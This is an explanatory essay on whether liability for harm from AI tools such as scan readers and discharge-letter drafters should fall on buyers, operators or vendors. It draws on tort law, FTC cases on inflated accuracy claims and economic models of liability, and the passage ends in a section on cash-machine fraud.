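# Who should answer for unsafe AI adoption: liability for buyers and users or for vendors

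## The question, the parties and the two arguments

Liability shifting means moving responsibility for harm from one party to another, by law, contract, sanction or public blame. When AI products cause harm in hospitals, courtrooms, cars and schools, the dispute is mostly over whether responsibility should fall on those who buy and use the product or on the company that sells it.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for tumours in chest scans. The brochure gives its accuracy as 99%, but on this hospital's patients it is right 88% of the time. One day a radiologist relies on it and sends home a man with lung cancer. The company that developed and sold the program is the vendor. The hospital, which chose the program and put it to use, is the buyer, which many laws call the "deployer". The radiologist, who used the program but may have had no say in the purchase, is the operator. The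 patient is the affected person, who neither bought nor ran the program but bears the loss if none of the others compensates him.

### How a party comes to pay

Newspapers can name the radiologist or the vendor, and public blame then drives away their patients or customers. A medical board can discipline the radiologist. The patient can sue for damages. A regulator can fine a company or restrict what it sells, though the patient may receive none of the money. The hospital and the vendor may also have divided the risk beforehand, in a contract the patient did not sign. A disclaimer, in which the vendor refuses responsibility for accuracy or results, leaves the loss with the hospital. An indemnity, a promise to pay the other side's losses from specified claims, can shift the loss to either party.

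If the patient sues, the outcome depends largely on whether the court applies negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a party owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often judge this with the Learned Hand formula, which Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies to AI. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If a $20,000 test on old scans would have removed a 5% chance of a $2 million injury, skipping the test was negligent because the expected loss was $100,000. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, regardless of how much care they took.

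Product liability law covers makers and sellers of defective products, and in the United States it mixes the two rules. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, sets out three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a soda bottle that explodes, and liability for it is strict. A design defect is a fault in the blueprint, which courts judge either by what consumers expect or by a cost-benefit test of whether a reasonable alternative design existed. The third kind is a failure to warn. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* adds that since 1998 the American Law Institute's guidance to judges has favoured the cost-benefit test for design defects, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Every copy of the scan-reading program has the same weakness, so the patient would have to claim a design defect or a failure to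 warn, where his case is harder.

Software vendors also have the advantage of selling their products as is, with disclaimers in terms that customers can rarely negotiate. Hyperdimensional describes the result as a "liability wall" that is only now starting to crack. If a court finds both the hospital and the vendor at fault, it may apply joint and several liability, which lets the patient collect the whole award from either.

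### The case for making buyers pay

According to the argument for buyer liability, vendors exaggerate because it helps them sell, and it helps them sell because buyers lose little by believing them. If a hospital's new program misses a tumour, for example, the patient bears most of the harm. If the hospital had to compensate the patient, it would want proof that the program works before signing a contract. Vendors with proof would then win contracts over those with only marketing claims, and deceptive marketing would no longer be profitable.

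US authorities have accused AI vendors of this kind of exaggeration. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a complaint against Workado, a company that sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%, about the same as chance. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing effectively. A case closer to the chest-scan example involved Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patient data. It claimed a rate of severe hallucinations (confident, plausible and false outputs) below 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general's office alleged that such figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces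 Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company denied wrongdoing, and the settlement was not financial.

The last step in the chain has some official support. Chris Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the FTC, said when explaining an action against the vendor Workado that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers. His remark supports the goal, but not pursuing it through buyers.

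The weak point is the middle step, which assumes that buyers who had to pay would demand proof. Smith School of Business' *With AI, It's Still a Buyer Beware World* tells organisations to ask what evidence a vendor used, where the data came from and how well it fits their own use, and to refuse answers full of jargon. This advice describes what demanding proof would look like, but it isn't evidence that liability would make buyers do it. A hospital facing lawsuits could instead buy insurance, give up on AI, or order its radiologists to double-check everything and blame them when they don't.

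Several writers want users to be responsible for reasons that have little to do with marketing. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard opposed SB-1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of large models. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) compares a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. If creators were liable anyway, Howard argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. Howard wants lawmakers to regulate uses in high-risk areas instead, including healthcare and criminal justice. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also asks regulators to target applications rather than technology. A company that sells a finished tumour detector is selling an application, so Howard's reasoning protects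 the developer of the underlying general model but leaves the detector's vendor exposed along with the hospital.

In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that users can prevent violations more cheaply than providers can. He opposed a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when users broke securities law with their tools, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. A brokerage has a compliance department and knows how it is using the model. Even an individual can get legal advice on one known activity more cheaply than a provider can guard against every possible violation. Solowey also expects plaintiffs to pursue the provider whenever it has more money than the user, so providers would regularly pay for what others did.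 The argument is strongest where the risk lies in the user's own field, as with securities rules, and much weaker where it lies inside the product, as with a false accuracy figure.

Selbst has a moral objection to moving everything to manufacturers: professionals could then shed their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer".

### The case for making vendors pay

The first point in reply is that buyers know less than vendors about how safe a product is. The vendor chose the training data and ran the tests, while the hospital has only the marketing material. Even an accurate figure may tell the hospital little: if one scan in a hundred shows cancer, a program that calls every scan clean is 99% accurate but misses every cancer. Rare errors are even harder to check. To be 95% confident that severe hallucinations occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a hospital would have to check about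 300,000 summaries and find none.

Buyers can detect a large exaggeration by testing a product on cases whose answers they already know. On 200 old scans with known diagnoses, a program that is 99% accurate should make about 2 mistakes, and one that is 88% accurate should make about 24. A customer with fifty articles of known authorship could have detected Workado's exaggeration. The argument that buyers cannot verify vendors' claims therefore holds for claims that depend on small differences in accuracy and for buyers who have no such cases, but much less for a hospital with an archive of diagnosed scans.

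The radiologist, who has to judge a single output, is in a harder position than the hospital. Htin points out that a hospital may adopt such a tool because it detects patterns invisible to human vision, in which case no amount of effort lets the clinician verify what it reports. The burden of precaution, B in the Hand formula, then approaches infinity, and the clinician is not negligent. Selbst reaches a similar result and worries that people injured by errors users could not have foreseen will regularly lose in court. Vendors can also plead that a harm was unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, predicts that developers will do so when a harm came about in a novel or obscure way, and argues that courts will misallocate responsibility if they accept this. If both the user's and the vendor's pleas succeed, the man with the tumour bears the whole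 loss.

The vendor-side argument then turns from knowledge to behaviour. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in a 2023 post, *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, and based it on three principles.

1. User errors are often design problems. Wentworth tells a story about a bomber, possibly the B-52, whose landing-gear and flap levers were identical and adjacent. Pilots kept retracting the gear as they landed, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the gear lever. Any one pilot could have been careful. Across all pilots and all landings, somebody was always going to pull the wrong lever.
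2. Liability is not a ban. A railway that must pay for the crops its sparks burn can go on running trains if they are worth more than the crops, and it passes some of the cost on in fares.
3. Liability should usually fall on whoever can most cheaply prevent the harm, the party economists call the least-cost avoider.

Together they support holding the manufacturer liable. If users as a group will never be careful enough, only a design change can reduce the harm, and only the manufacturer can make that change. Wentworth would extend this liability to hallucinations, deepfakes and reports that employees fake with a language model. AI companies would pay damages, raise their prices, and have a reason to build safer products.

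### Careless users, malicious users and the size of the bill

Wentworth wrote the principles to answer critics of an earlier post, *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*. One critic called liability for misuse "an absurd overreach" that ignored buyers' agency, and contrasted a driver killed by a badly made battery with one who got drunk and hit a tree. Another compared the idea to suing Adobe because teenagers forge driving licences in Photoshop.

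The best reply to the principles themselves separates carelessness from malice. A commenter wrote that designing against carelessness is often efficient, because the maker changes the product once and spares every user the effort of constant attention. Malice is different because refraining from a deliberate wrong takes the user no effort, while the maker has to defeat an adversary who adapts. The person who orders a fake report should therefore answer for it under Wentworth's own third principle.

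Wentworth partly conceded the point. The maker would still pay the victim, but could then sue whoever did the harm on purpose. This matters when the wrongdoer is too poor to pay the damages ("judgment-proof"). A gunman, for example, can do far more harm than he could ever pay for. The seller of the gun would have to cover the rest, so sellers would want to know their customers. Critics asked whether Boeing should then have paid for the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also noted that making aircraft more expensive reduces flying without reducing the number of terrorists. That seems right, and it limits the principle to harms that the maker can affect through its design or sales decisions. Harm from a vendor's false accuracy claim falls well within that limit, and a hospital that believes the claim is careless at worst.

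Another objection is that liability can amount to a ban, despite the claim that it does not. The claim holds for a $20,000 car with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. If the maker owes $10 million for each death, the price rises by $1,000 and most people still buy the car. But makers capture only part of the value of what they sell. If a product's total harm is less than its total benefit but more than the maker's share of that benefit, full liability can close down a worthwhile product unless the maker can raise its price enough. Free software is the extreme case because it has no price to raise.

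A commenter also predicted that vendors would have every customer sign a contract taking the liability back. Such a contract would bind the hospital but not the patient, so the legal rule matters most to affected persons such as the patient.

### Two meanings of "blaming users"

Some of the opposition to buyer responsibility is political. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that shaming individuals for how they use AI crowds out attention to the companies that design it. A line under the chat window telling people to check important information shifts the work of checking onto them, while the product still writes in a confident tone. The evidence for crowding out comes from studies of climate debates, where talk of personal virtue displaced policy discussion, so it applies to AI only by analogy.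 Maitra and colleagues also accept that courts are right to penalise lawyers who cite invented cases.

Their target is the individual at the keyboard, not an institutional buyer such as a hospital's purchasing committee. "Blaming users" can mean holding either the buyer or the operator responsible, and people on both sides switch between the two meanings. In an online argument about professionals and AI tools, the Hacker News commenter embedding-shape held that a carpenter who falls for an oversold hammer has done a bad job, whatever the toolmaker said. The commenter granted that managers sometimes force the tools on people, but still held the worker responsible. The point is fair for a self-employed carpenter, who is both buyer and operator, but less so for an employed radiologist, who did not choose the tool.

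In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system tends to absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose clogging set off the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

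Rules that require a human to review AI decisions can produce this outcome. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 40 such policies and found that people are unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies let vendors and agencies escape accountability. Green would make the buyer responsible without blaming the operator, by requiring the agency to justify its choice of algorithm before adopting it, show evidence that any human oversight works, and submit the justification to public review. But *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that a human reviewer is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy.

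Liability for buyers and liability for users have different effects because the buyer-side argument depends on the liable party being able to refuse the purchase. A hospital can ask for test results, run a trial, negotiate the indemnity or choose a competitor. A radiologist under threat of discipline can work more slowly or ignore the program, but the vendor is paid either way.

Wentworth's favourite precedent fits the case for buyer liability better than the case against manufacturers. In nineteenth-century factories, injured workers mostly bore their own losses. Workers' compensation then made employers pay a fixed sum for each injury regardless of fault, safety devices appeared on the machines, and accident rates fell. Employers had generally bought those machines rather than built them, and workers operated them, so the law moved the cost of injuries from operators to buyers. Other things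 changed in factories over the same period, so the fall in accident rates is not all due to the law.

Wentworth would make hospitals pay in the same way for any harm on their premises, but the analogy is weaker here because patients arrive already ill. A commenter gave the example of a crash victim with an 80% chance of survival under the best care. If a life is valued at $12.5 million, the hospital takes on $2.5 million of expected liability by admitting her. Subtracting the deaths that would have happened anyway solves this in theory, but the court would have to estimate them.

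Four questions help in judging any real case in which a buyer, an operator or a vendor had to pay.

- Who could have prevented the harm, and at what cost? More than one party often could.
- Who knew the true risk, or could have found it out before the product went into use?
- Who paid in the end, after insurance, indemnities and settlements? The party a court or newspaper names is often not the one that loses the money.
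- What changed afterwards? If buyer liability works as its supporters expect, buyers should start asking for evidence and vendors should start supplying it. If vendor liability works, the product itself should get safer, or its advertising more accurate.

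## What economic models predict when liability moves

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if everyone knows the risks and bargaining costs nothing, the amount of harm does not depend on whom the law holds liable. The parties will agree on the cheapest way of dealing with a harm, and prices will adjust to divide the cost between them. Economists call this the Coase theorem. Real markets never fully meet its conditions, but it is a useful starting point because the choice between holding buyers or vendors liable affects safety only where one of those conditions fails.

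### The same bill under either rule

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that drafts discharge letters. In a year, its staff use the tool to draft 10,000 letters, 5% of the letters contain a harmful error, and each error costs a patient $2,000. The vendor can cut the error rate to 1% for $300,000. The hospital can spend $150,000 to have staff check the letters, which catches half the errors.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
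| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Vendor only | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Hospital only | $150,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| Both | $450,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 |

The vendor's precaution costs twice as much as the hospital's, but the vendor is still the least-cost avoider because the combined cost of precaution and remaining harm is lower when the vendor acts. Once the vendor has fixed the tool, checking the letters as well would cost $150,000 and prevent only $100,000 of harm.

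If the vendor is liable, it fixes the tool, since $300,000 of work saves it $800,000 in damages. In a competitive market, it then raises its price by $500,000 to cover the work and the remaining damages.

If the hospital is liable instead and can see each tool's error rate, its cheapest option with the 5% tool is to check the letters, for a total of $650,000. With the 1% tool it would owe patients $200,000, so it will pay up to $450,000 more for that tool. The vendor can supply it for $300,000 more. The hospital pays that plus $200,000 in damages, again a total of $500,000. Under both rules the vendor fixes the tool and the hospital bears the cost, and the only difference is who compensates the patients.

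Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result for a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. An example is travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider may still invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

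Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety training, a is what production and accidents would cost even with a perfectly trained model, and b/N^β is the part that more training reduces. If a regulator transfers some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, a and b each split into a provider's share and a firm's share. The shares still add up to the same a and b, and these totals determine how much safety is worth buying. The provider raises its fees to cover its new costs, and safety investment and profits do not change.

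This holds only for liability that someone in the chain already bore. In the model, new liability makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes the product less profitable, which reduces the gain from investing in it. Investment rises if training can prevent most of the accidents that the new liability covers; otherwise it can fall. In the version with a liable provider, Tsoy lets the provider and each firm negotiate over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee, which comes close to assuming Coase's conditions.

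Hua and Spier (2020) conclude in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* that product liability is justified only when markets or contracts fail in some way, since informed buyers will pay extra for products that fail less often. AI products are prone to several of these market and contract failures.

### Error rates that buyers cannot see, or get wrong

Suppose the hospital is liable but cannot tell a tool with a 1% error rate from one with a 5% error rate before it buys. A vendor that spends $300,000 on the better version cannot charge more for it, because a rival can make the same claim without doing the work. No vendor improves its tool, and the hospital, expecting this, assumes a 5% error rate and pays for checks. The total is $650,000, which is $150,000 more than necessary. If the vendor is liable, the hospital's ignorance does not add to the total, because the vendor knows its own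 error rate and pays for the errors.

The hospital can try to buy the missing information. A reliable test that identified the 1% tool would save it $150,000, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount. If the test costs $20,000, the total is $520,000, and buyer liability does almost as well as vendor liability. This is how buyer liability is supposed to work, provided the errors are common enough for a test to reveal them.

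A vendor with a good tool could also offer an indemnity. Promising to pay for every error costs the vendor $200,000 if the tool's error rate is 1% and $1,000,000 if it is 5%, so the offer gives the hospital evidence of quality that a disclaimer does not. The two sides have then, in effect, agreed to vendor liability by contract.

The outcome is worse if the hospital no longer knows that it is ignorant and believes a brochure that falsely promises a 1% error rate. It then expects to owe $200,000, so it won't spend $150,000 on checks that it expects to save only $100,000. Nobody takes any precaution, and the harm is $1,000,000. A deceived buyer is therefore more dangerous than a suspicious one, even when both are fully liable. After budgeting for $200,000 and paying $1,000,000, the hospital will probably distrust the next brochure, but it will learn slowly if errors are rare or injured patients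 seldom sue.

Michael Spence showed in 1977 that markets generally go wrong when consumers misjudge a product's risks. Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, asked which liability rule is best when consumers underestimate their losses. They found that strict liability gives the best possible outcome if producers have no market power. Producers make the product as safe as it should be, and the price includes the damages, so consumers face the true cost whatever they believe.

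The answer changes when producers have market power, because a producer that can set its price already sells too little. Strict liability still makes the product safe enough, but output stays too low. Polinsky and Rogerson find that negligence can give the producer the same incentive to take care while leaving consumers to bear the remaining losses. Because consumers underestimate those losses, they buy more than they otherwise would, which partly offsets the effect of the monopolist's high price. With even more market power, no liability at all may be best. This argument relies on consumers' misjudgment and concerns consumers who are themselves injured. It is much less attractive when the loss falls on a patient who never chose the product.

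### Buyers who cannot pay

Liability deters a party only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose the buyer is not the hospital but a small clinic that would go bankrupt after paying $100,000. It would owe $1,000,000 with the 5% tool and $200,000 with the 1% tool, but would lose $100,000 either way. The clinic therefore has no reason to buy the better tool or check any letters, even if it understands the risk perfectly. Under buyer liability, nobody reduces the risk, and patients bear $900,000 of the $1,000,000 harm.

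Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied who should be liable when users injure other people with products such as guns, lawnmowers and cars. In their model, the chance of injury depends on the manufacturer's spending on safety and on the user's care. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, making them alone liable gives the best possible result. Users then take proper care, demand safe products, and buy the right quantity because the price plus their expected damages equals the product's true cost to society.

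When a user's wealth w is less than the victim's loss d, users take too little care and buy products that are too cheap and too dangerous. Hay and Spier's remedy, which they call residual-manufacturer liability, is for the user to pay as much as possible and the manufacturer to pay only the shortfall, d − w. In the clinic example, the vendor then owes $900,000 if it sells the 5% tool and $100,000 if it sells the 1% tool. The vendor therefore fixes the tool, and the total falls from $1,000,000 to $500,000. The clinic still checks nothing, because a check costs $150,000 and it cannot lose more than $100,000. Hay and Spier accept that users will still take too little care, though making users pay first gives them some incentive to take more.

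Their rule makes the user liable first because they assume that users can see how safe a product is, while manufacturers cannot see how carefully people use it. An AI tool with a hidden error rate violates the first assumption. Under the rule, a wealthy hospital using that tool would owe all the damages and the vendor would owe nothing, so the vendor would have no reason to fix it.

The rule can also backfire when a few users cause most of the harm. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers are harmless and value it at $12.99 each. The remaining 1% each cause $300 of harm that they cannot pay for, and value the product at $310.01. The average harm is $3 per buyer, so manufacturers who had to cover it would charge $13. The harmless buyers would then leave, and the price would rise to $310, which only the harmful buyers would pay. Something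 similar could happen to a general-purpose AI model sold at a single price, if the people who misuse it value it more than everyone else does. A vendor that can recognise risky customers and charge them more avoids the problem.

Another option is to require buyers to carry insurance, which compensates victims and brings the price of using a product closer to its true cost. But Hay and Spier point out that insurance by itself does not lead manufacturers to build safer products. And an insurer that cannot tell careful users from careless ones will charge both the average premium.

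Making the largest company in the chain liable would be simpler, since that company is the least likely to run out of money. It could pass on the cost through its prices or refuse customers who looked dangerous. But this rule would favour large vendors over small ones and tempt a vendor to sell its riskiest product through a subsidiary with no assets. A start-up may be as judgment-proof as the clinic, and no company could pay the full damages from a large enough catastrophe.

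### Patients outside the contract

If errors in the letters hurt only the hospital, there would be little need for the law to intervene. A hospital that could see the error rates would pay for the better tool to protect itself. But the errors hurt patients, who have no say in the purchase. If neither the hospital nor the vendor is liable, their only incentive to prevent the harm is to protect their reputations, and the harm stays at $1,000,000.

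If patients could bargain without obstacles, as in Coase's ideal case, they would pay for the fix themselves. It would cost each of 10,000 patients $30 and spare each $80 in expected harm. But nobody can assemble next year's patients in advance, and each patient would do best to let the others pay. The law therefore has to make somebody liable. Whether that should be the hospital or the vendor depends on the failures described above and on which of the two can take precautions more cheaply.

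### When checking is the cheaper precaution

Now suppose the vendor's fix costs $500,000. The total is then $700,000 if only the vendor acts and still $650,000 if only the hospital acts, so checking by the hospital is now the cheapest option.

A liable hospital that judges the risk correctly will check the letters whether or not it can see the error rate. A liable vendor will fix the tool, because $500,000 of work still saves it $800,000. The hospital then owes nothing, so it doesn't check the letters. The vendor would give the hospital a discount for checking if it knew that staff were reading the letters and not just clicking "approve". But it lacks that information, just as the hospital earlier lacked information about the tool.

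The totals under each rule are as follows. In the vendor's row, the vendor cannot see whether the hospital checks.

| Who is liable | Vendor's fix costs $300,000 | Vendor's fix costs $500,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital, which sees the error rate | $500,000 (vendor fixes) | $650,000 (hospital checks) |
| Hospital, which cannot see it and assumes 5% | $650,000 (hospital checks) | $650,000 (hospital checks) |
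| Hospital, which believes a false claim of 1% | $1,000,000 (nobody acts) | $1,000,000 (nobody acts) |
| Vendor | $500,000 (vendor fixes) | $700,000 (vendor fixes) |
| Nobody | $1,000,000 (nobody acts) | $1,000,000 (nobody acts) |

In this table, vendor liability costs at most $50,000 more than the best result, while buyer liability can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars more if the buyer is deceived. This comparison depends on the figures used. If the vendor's fix cost $900,000, for example, a liable vendor would sell the tool without the fix and pay the damages, and the hospital would still have no reason to check.

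The table also covers only one hospital, while software vendors usually have many customers. If twenty hospitals each run the same $20,000 test on the same tool, they spend $400,000 to learn what they could have learned from one published $20,000 test. Sharing a fix saves even more. If one $500,000 improvement works for all twenty hospitals, the total is $500,000 plus twenty times $200,000, or $4.5 million, compared with $13 million if every hospital checks its own letters. Checking was the cheapest option for one hospital, but the vendor's fix costs less once there are two.

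Tsoy also finds that the return on a provider's safety work grows with the number of firms using its model. The provider may still do too little of this work, because it bargains over its fee with each firm and captures only part of the work's value to them. The firms would gain as a group by paying for more, but separate negotiations don't lead them to do so.

Some of the repeated testing is useful, however. A scan-reading program may do worse on one hospital's patients than advertised. Finding this out requires a test at that hospital, and improving the program for other patients may not help there. Tsoy's model accounts for this by making the provider's training less effective for each firm's task than training on the firm's own data. The case for giving buyers some of the liability is stronger when errors depend more on local conditions.

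### Experts who can check the AI's work

In the discharge-letter example, checking always catches half the errors, and the vendor has only one improvement to make. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, let the vendor choose how accurate to make its tool and let an expert decide when its answers need checking. The expert may be a doctor, an architect or a lawyer (who might, for example, check citations that an AI supplied). The expert both buys and operates the tool. Events run in this order:

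1. The vendor starts with a tool of accuracy ρ0, which is public knowledge. It can pay to raise the accuracy to ρ, but nobody outside the company can see whether it has. It then sets a price.
2. The expert sees the price, estimates ρ and decides whether to buy.
3. The tool predicts whether a risky course of action, such as surgery, would harm the patient. With probability ρ it is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. It is therefore right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so a tool with ρ = 0.8 is right 90% of the time.
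4. The expert can supervise the tool at a cost k. Supervision exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.
5. The expert chooses. The safe course gains nothing and harms nobody. The risky course is worth V to the expert, but with probability q it does the patient harm H, which is larger than V. The expert then also suffers a loss d, which stands for damage to reputation and concern for the patient.

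Most of the paper deals with high-risk activities, where q is greater than V/(H + d). An expert who had to pay for the harm would not attempt these activities without encouragement from the tool.

Under operator liability the expert pays H, and so weighs every cost and benefit that matters to society. The expert therefore supervises and acts exactly as society would want, given the tool's accuracy. The paper illustrates its results with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. With these values, its formulas imply that the expert ignores the tool and takes the safe course if ρ is below about 0.14. Between 0.14 and 0.89, the expert checks any answer that favours the risky course. Above 0.89, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the expert trusts the tool.

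Under what the paper calls developer liability, the vendor pays H if the expert followed the tool's advice. With the same values, the expert now risks only an expected reputational loss of qd = 1.2 to gain V = 4, which looks worthwhile even before the tool gives its advice. The expert therefore goes ahead whenever the tool approves and never checks.

Proposition 1 covers experts who care more about their reputation, so that qd is greater than V. Vendor liability still distorts their choices, but it can do so in either direction. They may check too little and take too many risks, or they may check too much. If a tool is so poor that a liable expert would ignore it and play safe, an expert who isn't liable may take the risk of using it, and check its answer first to protect their reputation. An expert who isn't liable may also avoid a tool that a liable expert would have used and checked, if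 protecting their reputation isn't enough reason to check.

### Why the best rule changes as AI improves

Operator liability is the better rule if only the expert's behaviour is considered, but it gives the vendor no reason to improve the tool. The price depends on how accurate the expert believes the tool is. Because the expert cannot see what the vendor has spent on improving it, the vendor earns more by not spending, whatever the expert believes. The expert works this out and expects only the baseline accuracy ρ0, which is what the vendor delivers.

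Under vendor liability, a more accurate tool reduces the damages the vendor expects to pay. If the expert doesn't supervise, harm occurs when the activity is dangerous (probability q), the tool is hallucinating (1 − ρ) and the coin toss favours going ahead (1/2). Expected damages are therefore q(1 − ρ)H/2, and the vendor improves the tool until a further unit of accuracy would cost qH/2. If the expert supervises, only the hallucinations the expert misses cause harm, and the incentive shrinks to (1 − m)qH/2. In both cases the vendor invests less than is socially optimal, because it ignores what greater accuracy is worth to the expert.

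Proposition 2 compares the two rules by the combined profits of vendor and expert. This total also measures social welfare in the model because damages fully compensate the patient. Operator liability can produce the higher total only if supervision is worth its cost and baseline accuracy (ρ0) is in the middle range where a liable expert would supervise. Once ρ0 is high enough, vendor liability always produces the higher total.

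The paper's illustrative values again show the trade-off. If ρ0 is 0.5, so that the tool is right 75% of the time, vendor liability raises ρ to about 0.63. But nobody checks the tool any more, and combined profits are 0.99, compared with 1.12 under operator liability. If ρ0 is 0.8, vendor liability raises ρ to about 0.89, and combined profits are 2.19, compared with 2.04 under operator liability. Vendor liability starts to produce higher combined profits at a ρ0 of about 0.65, when the tool is right roughly 83% of the time. Because the values are made up, they can't be used to estimate where that threshold would fall for real radiology or legal software.

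The choice of rule also doesn't matter for high-risk activities if the tool is so poor that nobody would use it for them under either rule. Low-risk activities are worth attempting even without advice, so the expert acts the same way under both rules. Vendor liability is always better for these activities because only that rule improves the tool.

According to Proposition 3, an apparent improvement such as better supervision (a higher m) can make things worse, because it can lead a liable vendor to make the tool less accurate than it should be. In the discharge-letter example, fixing the tool saves a liable vendor $800,000 if nobody checks the letters, but only $400,000 if a conscientious hospital checks them anyway. If the fix costs $420,000, the vendor may therefore leave the tool as it is and rely on the hospital, for a total cost of $650,000. Fixing the tool and skipping the checks would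 have cost $620,000.

Greater concern for reputation can have a similar effect. The expert may refuse to follow a tool below some minimum accuracy, and a vendor that cannot convince the expert that its tool will reach that level has no reason to invest. Even a better baseline can reduce profits under vendor liability if it makes the tool just good enough for the expert to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile.

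One compromise is to make the expert pay unless the expert supervised the tool, in which case the vendor pays. De Chiara and colleagues call this conditional liability. It rewards checking so strongly that experts check too much. In the discharge-letter example with the original $300,000 fix, the hospital spends $150,000 on checks to escape $200,000 of liability, even with the 1% tool. The vendor still fixes the tool, since that cuts its own damages from $500,000 to $100,000. The total cost is $550,000, compared with $500,000 without the checks. When the fix costs $500,000, the same rule gives the lowest total cost, because the hospital checks and the vendor does not fix the tool.

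Proposition 4 adds this compromise to the comparison and leaves little room for pure operator liability. If a court can tell whether the expert supervised, operator liability can be the best of the three rules only when four conditions hold together:

- Supervision is worth its cost.
- Baseline accuracy is in the middle range.
- The expert's concern for reputation is minor.
- The expert cannot prove in court what the supervision found.

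However, courts may often be unable to apply the compromise. A log can record that a doctor opened a file, but not how carefully the doctor read it. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and add that litigation over the quality of supervision could be very expensive. The compromise is also worse than plain vendor liability for tools that are already very accurate, because the expert stops checking and therefore stays liable, so the vendor has no reason to improve the tool further.

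### The assumptions behind the result

In the model, the expert never sees the vendor's investment but always predicts it correctly, so nobody is fooled. With false advertising, operator liability would work less well than it does in the model, because an expert who wrongly believed that ρ was above 0.89 would stop checking. Buyers would have to find the deception before their liability could help, and the model has no stage at which they could run a test.

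The model also treats m as fixed while the tool improves. If better tools make hallucinations that are harder to spot, supervision loses its value sooner, and the change to vendor liability should come earlier. But the model also assumes that both parties can always pay damages. A vendor with few assets would have less reason to improve its tool, even under full liability, and De Chiara and colleagues accept that this might call for regulation in advance.

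They leave out contracts that move the liability afterwards, though they mention that Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers if copyright holders sue them over material its AI generated. Their model suggests such a promise can attract customers and commit the vendor to avoiding infringements. If vendors made similar promises for medical or legal errors, operator liability would give vendors more reason to improve their tools than the model predicts.

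The model does not fit an employed radiologist well, because the radiologist did not choose the tool. Holding the hospital liable does not make the radiologist careful unless the hospital provides enough time for checking.

The case for vendor liability in these models depends most on the assumption that outsiders cannot see ρ. If they can, the vendor can charge for accuracy, and operator liability leads to both the right investment and the right amount of checking. Hay and Spier reach the same conclusion for buyers who can pay damages and can see how safe a product is. The case for vendor liability is therefore weaker where an independent test can establish a tool's error rate and buyers trust the result.

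## Card and payment fraud: what happened when banks or customers paid

Payment fraud has little to do with AI, but it is a useful test of these predictions because lawmakers, courts and card companies have shifted liability for the same kind of loss between customers, banks and shops. Researchers have recorded some of what followed.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

In early 1980, somebody withdrew $800 from Dorothy Judd's account at Citibank in New York in two cash-machine transactions. Judd testified that she was at work both times, and her employer confirmed it in a letter. The bank produced a computer printout, and a branch manager testified that only the customer could know the PIN. In *Judd v. Citibank*, Judge Marmarellis (1980) declined to rule that a credible customer contradicted by a machine faces an "unmeetable burden of proof".

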